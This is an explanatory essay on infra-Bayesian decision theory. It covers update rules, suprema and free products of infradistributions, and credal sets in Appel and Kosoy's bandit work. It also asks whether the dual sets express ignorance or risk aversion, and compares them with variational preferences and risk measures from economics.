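This is the blend for a single observation with likelihood LL′. The first update also shifted and rescaled h, but the second rescaling removes both effects because it again sets the values at 0 and 1. Two updates with the same u therefore equal one update on the product of the likelihoods, and their order doesn't matter. If both observations are events, the product is the indicator of their intersection.

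We also have to check that neither update divides by zero when the combined update doesn't. The first update's divisor is h(L + (1 − L)u) − h((1 − L)u). The combined update's divisor is the difference between the values of h at two functions that lie between these two, so by monotonicity it is no larger. If the combined divisor is positive, the first divisor is therefore positive too, and so is the second, because it is a positive multiple of the combined one.

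The rule holds in the three-outcome example. With every ruled-out outcome worth 1, the agent first learns "a or b" and then "a". The second observation turns the pairs ((0.75, 0.25), 0) and ((0.125, 0.375), 0.5) into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.125, 0.875), which rescale to (1, 0) and (1/6, 5/6). Learning "a" at once turns μ and ν into (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9), which rescale to the same two pairs.

If the second update uses a different off-event function u′, the two updates still combine into one. The combined update's off-event function is a weighted average of u and u′, with weights proportional to 1 − L and L(1 − L′). For events, this means each ruled-out outcome keeps the value the agent attached to it when it was ruled out.

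### Combining information

The supremum of two beliefs combines what they say. From here on, payoffs can be any bounded continuous function, since suprema behave badly on [0, 1]. The larger of h₁(f) and h₂(f) usually isn't concave in f, so the supremum has to be the lowest concave, monotone functional that is at least as high as both. Its formula is

sup { p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂) : p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂ ≤ f },

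where p ranges from 0 to 1 and f₁ and f₂ range over all payoff functions. To evaluate a single bet, we have to search through every way of splitting it. On the set side, a pair lies on or above both functionals exactly when it belongs to both sets, so the supremum is the intersection.

Suppose that one source tells the agent that a has probability at least 1/2, and another says the same about b. A third outcome, c, is also possible. The two functionals are

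h₁(f) = f(a)/2 + min(f)/2 and h₂(f) = f(b)/2 + min(f)/2.

The only distribution in both credal sets is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so a bet that pays 1 unless c happens is worth 1. Under either source alone, it is worth only 1/2. To get 1 from the formula, we have to notice that the payoffs (1, 1, 0) are the average of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The bet (2, 0, 0) is worth 1 under the first source, and (0, 2, 0) is worth 1 under the second.

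Appel and Kosoy also use sets to show which properties the supremum keeps. Upper completion now adds only constants, so a minimal point (m, b) of the intersection lies above minimal points (m, b₁) and (m, b₂) of the two sets, and its offset b is the larger of b₁ and b₂. If all the minimal points of both sets have offset 0, so do those of the intersection. If they all have scale 1, so do those of the intersection, because m is the same. If their scale and offset always add up to 1, then b₁ = b₂ = b, so the sum is also 1 in the intersection. The supremum therefore preserves homogeneity, C-additivity and cohomogeneity, respectively, and it also preserves crispness, which follows from the first two.

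The difference is greatest for compact almost-support. Appel and Kosoy first proved that the supremum has this property by working with functionals. They had to change f₁ and f₂ outside a compact set while keeping both continuous and their mixture below a given function. They used Michael's selection theorem, which finds a continuous choice of points from a suitable family of convex sets, and had to check several cases to show that its conditions held. On sets, the matching condition is that all the measures lie in one compact set. An intersection meets this condition immediately because its measures already occur in each of the original sets.

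An intersection can be nonempty and still not be normalised. To be an infradistribution without rescaling, it must contain a pair with offset 0 and a pair whose scale and offset add up to 1. Suppose one belief is min(P, Q) and the other is the minimum of Q and certainty of y. The line from P's weights to Q's and the line from (0, 1) to Q's weights meet only at Q. The intersection therefore consists of Q and the pairs above it, which all have offsets of at least 1/4, so the constant 0 has the value 1/4.

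This test also works for infinitely many beliefs. In each set, the pairs with offset 0 form a compact set, and so do the pairs whose scale and offset add up to 1. If every finite group of the beliefs has a normalised supremum, then any finite number of these compact sets of the same kind share a point, so by compactness all sets of that kind do. The intersection of the whole family is therefore an infradistribution.

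The free product, which combines beliefs about two quantities without assuming how they are related, is also simple to describe as a set. It contains every pair on the joint space whose images for the two quantities belong to the original sets. For two coins each known to be fair, these are the joint distributions that give each coin probability 1/2 of heads, together with any offsets. The probability p that both land heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. A bet on two heads therefore has a worst-case value of 0, and a bet on at least one head has a worst-case value of 1/2, because it wins with probability 1 − p.

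### Finite lists of pairs

Pairs are also easier to work with when there are only a few of them. We needed only two short lists of numbers to store the result of the three-outcome update. Taking the infimum of two functionals is just as simple, since we can combine their lists of pairs and delete any that are redundant.

Some operations make the lists long. If an agent mixes n hypotheses with two pairs each, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose one pair from each, although some of the resulting averages may be redundant. Taking the minimum for each hypothesis and averaging the n results is a quicker way to find the value of one bet. The set form is also awkward for the semidirect product, in which a belief about one quantity determines the belief about the next, because Murphy's second-stage choice of a pair must be a measurable function of the first outcome.

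### Sets in recent learning theory

Kosoy's and Appel's recent papers on learning define beliefs as sets of ordinary probability distributions, called credal sets. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and collects rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know. On each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's credal set. The agent's regret is how far its rewards fall short of the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm.

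*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) generalises this setting. Beliefs are again credal sets with worst-case expectations, and a model assigns a credal set to each action. One example is a household robot that can use fixed distributions to predict how objects move but can describe people's behaviour only with a set of distributions.

In the earlier theory's terms, these beliefs are all crisp. They have no scales or offsets, since neither definition conditions a credal set on part of an outcome. The program by Aryal and colleagues does update its beliefs, and its pairs keep both the scale and the offset.

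Sets suit a learner because its data come from some actual distribution. Appel and Kosoy call an environment consistent with a model if, after any history, the distribution of observations for each action belongs to the set that the model assigns to that action. The distribution may change from round to round as long as it stays in the set. They also need to measure how nearly one belief Ψ is contained in another belief Φ. For a distance D between distributions, they use

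D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of the smallest D(μ, ν) with ν in Φ.

If Ψ says that red has a probability of at most 0.1 and Φ says at most 0.25, the distance from Ψ to Φ is 0, and the distance from Φ to Ψ is 0.15 if D is total variation distance. Functionals can still express containment, because Ψ is contained in Φ exactly when Ψ's worst-case expectation is at least as high as Φ's for every payoff function. But the regret bounds use the Hellinger distance, which compares the densities of two distributions and can't be written as directly in terms of worst-case expectations.

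The functional still appears wherever the agent uses a model to predict a reward, but the agent needs its value at only one payoff function per action. The bound for their main algorithm depends on two errors: the distance from the estimated set to the true model's set, and the amount by which the estimated worst-case reward exceeds the reward the agent can expect. A small first error guarantees a small second one for single distributions, but not for sets. Suppose an action can succeed with any probability under the true model, always succeeds under the estimate, and in fact always fails. The estimated set lies inside the true one, so the first error is 0, but the second is 1 because the agent expects a reward of 1 and gets 0.

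## Does the recovered set describe what the agent does not know, or only how cautious it is?

The duality theorem assigns a set to every suitable concave functional, regardless of why the functional is concave. An agent that is sure of every probability can still have such a functional because it dislikes risk.

### A fair coin and a cautious agent

An agent bets on a coin that it knows to be fair. Payoffs are amounts of money from 0 to 1, and the agent values an amount c at u(c) = 2c − c², so each further gain is worth less to it than the one before. Its value for a bet f, which pays f(H) on heads and f(T) on tails, is the expected utility

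h(f) = E[u(f)] = ( u(f(H)) + u(f(T)) )/2.

The functional h is concave and monotone because u is, and normalised because u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The slope of u is at most 2, so h is also Lipschitz and is therefore a bounded infradistribution.

To find its set, write the weights of a measure m as ρ(H)/2 and ρ(T)/2. Then ρ is the density of m relative to the fair coin, and m(f) = E[ρf]. The least offset for m is the largest value of E[u(f) − ρf], which we can maximise on each side of the coin separately. Each side repeats the earlier single-outcome example 2t − t², with ρ as the slope, so for ρ between 0 and 2 the least offset is

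E[(1 − ρ/2)²].

Upper completion supplies the rest of the set. If ρ is above 2 on one side, the best c on that side is 0, and the pair lies above the pair with ρ = 2 on that side. If ρ is negative, the best c is 1, and the pair lies above the pair with ρ = 0. When ρ is strictly between 0 and 2 on both sides, the pair's plane touches the graph of h at payoffs strictly between 0 and 1, so the pair is minimal. The set therefore has a square of minimal points, even though the agent considers only one distribution.

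The expected utility of the bet (0, 1), which pays 1 on tails, is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The table gives its value under five members of the set.

| Density (ρ(H), ρ(T)) | Weights on heads and tails | Least offset | Value of the bet (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

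The minimum over the set is 1/2, as it should be. It comes from a coin that always lands heads, with an offset of 1/2, even though the agent doesn't suspect the coin of always landing heads. The set also contains the fair coin, but only with an offset of at least 1/4, and it isn't the worst case for this bet.

The agent's choices between bets don't even determine this set. Let e(f) be the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as f. Solving u(e) = h gives

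e(f) = 1 − √(1 − h(f)) = 1 − √E[(1 − f)²].

Since e rises whenever h does, both rank all bets in the same order. But e is also concave, monotone, normalised and Lipschitz, so it has a set of its own. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[σ(1 − f)] is at most √E[(1 − f)²] for every density σ with E[σ²] = 1, with equality when σ is proportional to 1 − f. So e(f) is the worst case over the measures with σ ≥ 0 and E[σ²] = 1, each with offset 1 − E[σ]. Taking σ = 1 gives the fair coin with offset 0, which the set for h doesn't contain. Someone who saw only which bets the agent prefers could not tell which set to attribute to it. The choice matters when the agent averages its values with those of other hypotheses, because the average depends on the values themselves, not just their order.

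A second agent could arrive at the same h through ignorance alone. Suppose it values money linearly and thinks that the coin might not be tossed, in which case it gets either 0 (outcome z₀) or 1 (outcome z₁). Suppose also that its credal set contains one distribution for each minimal pair in the set for h. Each distribution has half the pair's weights on heads and tails, half its offset on z₁, and the remaining probability on z₀. For instance, ((1, 0), 1/2) becomes probability 1/2 of heads, 1/4 of z₁ and 1/4 of z₀. The remaining probability is never negative, because the scale plus the offset is E[1 + ρ²/4], which is at most 2. If the agent then learns that the coin was tossed, updating and rescaling leave it with h.

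The same construction works for every bounded infradistribution, with a fraction smaller than half if the scales are larger. So some form of ignorance could always explain the functional, but for the risk-averse agent that explanation is false.

### The argument in the comments

In the comments on the introduction to infra-Bayesianism, Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that he saw nothing that forces an agent to assume the worst. He called risk aversion the obvious justification, but said that human risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning. Kosoy replied that the two may not be so different, because by the duality an infradistribution is a concave expectation functional. Such functionals seemed to her a fairly general way to add risk aversion to decision theory.

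Rohin objected that a belief should also reflect reality, and that one object may not be able to both do this and express caution if the two are unrelated. He imagined an endless string of bits in which a fair coin produces the even-numbered bits and some other agent chooses the odd-numbered ones, perhaps with a slight preference for 1. A risk-averse agent might make a small bet on a 1 in some odd position. An agent whose belief "reflects reality" might have Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits and never bet on them. If we started from the risk-averse agent's functional and used duality to get a set, would that set mean anything to us?

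Kosoy answered with a point about the size of bets. Suppose that utility is linear in money and the belief is crisp. If the agent has wealth w and stakes s on a bet with net gain g per unit, its value is h(w + sg) = w + s·h(g), which is linear in s, so it is always optimal to stake either everything or nothing. Other infradistributions allow something in between. In her example there are two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the belief is

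h(f) = min( 3f(0) , f(1) ).

The agent has half a dollar and can bet any part of it at even odds. If it stakes s on outcome 1, the value is the smaller of 3(1/2 − s) and 1/2 + s. The maximum value is 3/4, at s = 1/4.

This shows that an infradistribution can produce the cautious bet that Rohin described. It doesn't show what the number 3 stands for, and he replied that the set seemed to rationalise his behaviour when it ought to follow from the facts of the situation. The risk-averse agent from the coin example gives his complaint some force. If it knows that outcome 1 has probability 3/4, its expected utility from a stake of s is

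1 − (3/4)(1/2 − s)² − (1/4)(1/2 + s)²,

which is also highest at s = 1/4. The two agents make the same bet, one with known odds and a curved utility, the other with linear utility and a set of measures.

Kosoy then wrote that a crisp infradistribution can be read as a claim that the true distribution is in the set. If the claim is true, the agent's expected payoff is at least h(f). Otherwise, there is no guarantee. A general infradistribution gives a lower bound that varies with the true distribution. Kosoy compared it to a fuzzy set, to which things can belong by degrees, and wrote that one can formally define these degrees for homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive infradistributions.

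Her betting example is homogeneous, so every offset is 0. If λμ is in the set, then μ(f) ≥ h(f)/λ, and we can naturally take 1/λ, for the smallest such λ, as the degree to which μ belongs to the set.

| True probability of outcome 1 | Smallest scale λ | Lower bound on the expected payoff | Expected payoff of the optimal bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | h(f) | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 2h(f)/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 3 | h(f)/3 | 1/4 |

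The optimal bet leaves the agent with 1/4 or 3/4 of a dollar, and its value is h(f) = 3/4, so all three bounds are exact for this bet. The set is a sensible description of the world if the agent thinks outcome 1 is certain but wants some protection in case it isn't.

The same reading fits the fair coin less well. Together, the pairs in the set for h whose measures are multiples of the fair coin μ give the bound u(μ(f)) ≥ h(f). For the bet (0, 1), this means the expected payoff is at least 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, which is true, but the agent knows the expected payoff is exactly 0.5. The set also gives bounds for biased coins, which the agent has ruled out. So Kosoy's distinction explains what claims about the world a general infradistribution can represent, but we can't tell from the functional alone whether the agent has any reason to make them.

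Kosoy also favored worst-case reasoning because it gives guarantees. If an agent can learn a class of hypotheses and the true environment satisfies one of them, then in the limit of a very patient agent it attains at least the expected utility associated with that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning, which Rohin had suggested might do equally well, gives no such guarantee. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem about a series of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected utility for every environment. Under mild assumptions, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which the best policy is the one that meets the strictest requirement possible. On this view, a set can encode what a designer requires of a policy, which is not ignorance and not quite the same as a preference for caution.

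Appel accepted the reading that had made Rohin uneasy. He wrote that all risk aversion can be interpreted as radical uncertainty about some aspects of the environment, together with an assumption that the parts one can't predict will turn out as badly as possible. The construction with z₀ and z₁ supports this for bounded infradistributions by producing the uncertainty explicitly. But if an interpretation is always available, it can't be evidence that the agent is uncertain. "All" is also too strong, because an agent that is cautious about some amounts and likes to gamble with others doesn't have a concave expected utility.

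Appel's reply about the odd bits seems to me the better one on the question of meaning. An infra-Bayesian agent has several hypotheses. One may treat the odd bits as completely unknown while another constrains them, and a good policy would bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing. The data then affect which set the agent uses. This fits Diffractor and Vanessa's purpose in introducing such hypotheses, which was to learn regularities in the world. With the fair coin, though, the agent still values the next bet by the same h after a million tosses, because it had nothing to learn about the odds and the tosses don't change its utility.

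Another commenter had been considering the same mathematical object as a weaker replacement for utility functions. They interpreted concavity as an ability to compromise, reasoning that an agent can bargain with others if it values a 50% chance of getting what it wants at least half as much as getting it for certain. Rohin agreed with the mathematics but was confused about the philosophy, which he proposed setting aside for a while.

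### How economists separate the two

Decision theorists use the Anscombe–Aumann framework as a standard way to keep risk aversion out of the set. In this framework, an act assigns each state of the world a lottery with stated odds rather than a sum of money. Theorists first infer the utility function u from the agent's choices between lotteries that don't depend on the state. They then measure payoffs in utility and examine how the agent treats states whose probabilities it may not know.

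This test distinguishes the two agents with the same h for the coin. The risk-averse agent would swap a wheel that pays 1 with a published probability of 1/2 for a sure payment of about 0.29, while the agent with linear utility would want 0.5. Once we measure the first agent's payoffs in utility, its functional for the coin is the ordinary expectation, whose only minimal point is the fair coin with offset 0. We got the square of minimal points because we had put money into a formula meant for utility. Appel and Kosoy's payoff functions are utilities, so under their convention f should already include ordinary risk aversion.

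Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, used this framework to characterise the agents that rank acts by

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) },

where p ranges over probability distributions. They take u to represent attitudes to risk and the penalty c to capture attitudes to ambiguity, their word for uncertainty without known probabilities. In the terms of the duality theorem, c(p) is an offset and every scale is 1.

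Separating out u does not settle how much of c reflects doubt and how much reflects dislike of doubt. When utilities are bounded, several penalty functions can give the same V. If the agent has a single distribution μ and utilities from 0 to 1, the lowest possible penalty for p is its total variation distance from μ, which is finite for every p, and the highest is infinite for every p except μ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues studied this range in 2015, and took the lowest penalty to describe the agent's attitude to uncertainty and the highest to describe the uncertainty it perceives. By that standard, the full upper-complete set does not describe what the agent doesn't know, because it contains every distribution even when the agent has no doubts.

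The identification problem is practical as well. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, widely used in macroeconomics, are variational preferences whose penalty is a multiple θ of the relative entropy from a reference distribution. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the minimum is a logarithm,

−θ log E[e^(−u(f)/θ)],

with the expectation under the reference distribution. This ranks acts exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with the more sharply curved utility −e^(−u/θ) would. If we see only bets whose money payoffs depend on the state, we can't separate fear of a wrong model from stronger risk aversion. Lotteries with known odds again make the difference, because they fix u. Strzalecki, in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, links the parameters of the criterion to observable behaviour, so that one can measure them from choices.

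### Earlier theorems, compared by scale and offset

Before 2020, economists and financial mathematicians had represented several classes of functional as worst cases, including variational preferences. Each class corresponds to a restriction on the scale λ and the offset b.

| Class | Worst case taken over | Restriction | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple priors (1989) | p(f), for p in a set | λ = 1, b = 0 | The priors the agent takes seriously |
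| Variational preferences | p(f) + c(p) | λ = 1 | c: attitude to ambiguity |
| Convex risk measures | p(f) + c(p) | λ = 1 | c: how far to discount a scenario |
| Confidence functions | p(f)/φ(p) | b = 0, λ ≥ 1 | φ: confidence in p |
| Cash-subadditive risk measures | m(f) + c(m) | λ ≤ 1 | Missing weight: discounting or default |

The multiple priors of Gilboa and Schmeidler are the crisp case. For variational preferences, the signs agree with Appel and Kosoy's, since both add the penalty and take a minimum, and requiring the lowest penalty to be 0 gives h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The domains differ because acts in the economic theory need not be continuous in the state, and the probabilities need only be finitely additive. Ball's *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (2023) proves the representation using the algebraic form of the Hahn–Banach theorem, without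 the topology on the space of acts that Appel and Kosoy need to get countably additive measures.

A risk measure gives the capital that a financial position requires, so it falls as payoffs rise, and h is its negative. Cheridito and colleagues write ϕ(f) as a maximum of μ(f) minus a penalty. The change of signs we used earlier, h(f) = −ϕ(−f), turns this into a minimum of μ(f) plus the same penalty. They note that if adding a constant to f always adds the same constant to ϕ(f), the penalty is infinite for every measure that isn't a probability measure, which leaves λ = 1, as in the C-additive row of the earlier table.

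Chateauneuf and Faro (2009) use a confidence function φ with values up to 1, and take the minimum only over distributions whose confidence reaches some positive threshold α. Each expectation is divided by φ(p), which gives a scale of 1/φ(p) and no offset. Utilities must be non-negative, because dividing a negative expectation by a low confidence would make it more negative and so give a doubtful distribution more influence on the minimum. On payoffs from 0 to 1, this closely matches homogeneous infradistributions, where normalisation keeps λ at 1 or above and a Lipschitz constant L gives the threshold α = 1/L. The degrees of membership we found in Kosoy's betting example (1, 2/3 and 1/3) are confidences of this kind.

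El Karoui and Ravanelli's cash-subadditive risk measures (2009) drop the rule that a sure extra payment of c in the future reduces the capital needed today by exactly c. It may reduce it by less, because interest rates are uncertain or the payer may default. For h this means

h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c for every c ≥ 0.

Together with monotonicity, the inequality h(f + d) ≤ h(f) + d for constants d ≥ 0 is equivalent to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If g is never more than d above f, then h(g) ≤ h(f + d) ≤ h(f) + d. So λ ≤ 1, provided that payoffs may be arbitrarily large and negative. The condition h(1) = 1 isn't part of the definition, and imposing it by rescaling can raise λ above 1. Appel's revised infradistributions, which have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and no normalisation, are therefore closer to this class than the 2020 ones were.

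The functional h for the risk-averse coin satisfies none of these restrictions, since its minimal points have scales from 0 to 2 and offsets from 0 to 1. It still has a precedent in the 2015 theorem of Cheridito and colleagues, which, without the condition on constants, allows measures of any finite total weight, each with its own penalty.

### What Appel and Kosoy claimed as new

In *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, Appel and Kosoy acknowledged that others had studied sets of distributions as imprecise probability, and that Shige Peng had written a book on nonlinear expectations. They learned of this work after developing the ideas independently. They claimed that their two main innovations were adding extra data to the sets to get a dynamically consistent update rule, and connecting the theory to environments and reinforcement learning.

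Variational preferences already attach a constant to each distribution, and Cheridito and colleagues' representation also varies the total weight, so the scales and offsets were not mathematically new. Economists infer the penalty from an agent's choices, whereas in infra-Bayesianism an update computes both the scale and the offset. When a set arises from updating a credal set, its scales and offsets have a definite meaning that can't be determined from the functional alone.

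Kosoy also conceded in the comments that the correct update rule was already in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. They treated beliefs as orderings of actions, without a-measures or nonlinear functionals, but the result is equivalent. She said the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, which means studying sequential decisions, which hypotheses an agent can learn, and bounds on its regret. She also considered the applications to puzzles such as Newcomb's problem new. In these puzzles, the environment contains a predictor of the agent's choice. She noted a partial precedent even for the regret bounds, a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on zero-sum games, whose result can be read as a bound for an infra-Bayesian agent in a changing environment.
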